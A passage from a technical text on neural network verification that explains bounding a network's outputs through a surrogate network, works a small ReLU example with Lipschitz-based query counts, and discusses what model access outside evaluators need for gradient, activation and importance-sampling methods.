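Without the owner's cooperation, an outsider can train a surrogate network to imitate the original's outputs, then verify the surrogate instead. Let F be the original and s the surrogate. If s stays between ℓ and u, and the two networks never differ by more than ε, then F stays between ℓ − ε and u + ε. A verifier can prove the bounds on s, but ε must hold for every allowed input, and proving that is another output-range problem, this time for F − s.

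At 201 evenly spaced queries from −1 to 1, g exactly matches the surrogate ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A verifier can prove that the surrogate never exceeds 1, but g reaches 2.501. The largest difference between the two is 2, at the tip of the spike. Adding this to the surrogate's bound gives a correct upper bound of 3 for g.

A Lipschitz constant could bound the difference between g and the surrogate at inputs between the queried ones. The constants are 2001 for g and 1 for the surrogate, so their difference has a slope of at most 2002. To prove that the two never differ by more than 0.1, we would need queries about 0.0001 apart, or about 20,000 in all. A uniform grid needs as many to bound g directly, so the surrogate saves no queries. If a probabilistic bound on the difference is enough, conformal prediction can provide one, as in NNV.

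Surrogates are more useful for finding counterexamples. An outsider can use the surrogate's gradients and layer rules to look for an input that breaks the property, then test that input on the original with a single query. If the input also breaks the property on the original, the counterexample is real, however poorly the surrogate matches the original elsewhere.

### Access for outside evaluators

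The methods an outside evaluator can use depend on what access the owner gives beyond queries. Gradient searches need backpropagation, QLD needs activations, and layer-by-layer bounds need the weights. Importance sampling with an altered model could work with less access. The owner could run the altered model and give the evaluator each answer with its probability under both the altered and original models. The evaluator could then calculate the estimate without seeing any weights, but would have to trust the owner to report the probabilities correctly.
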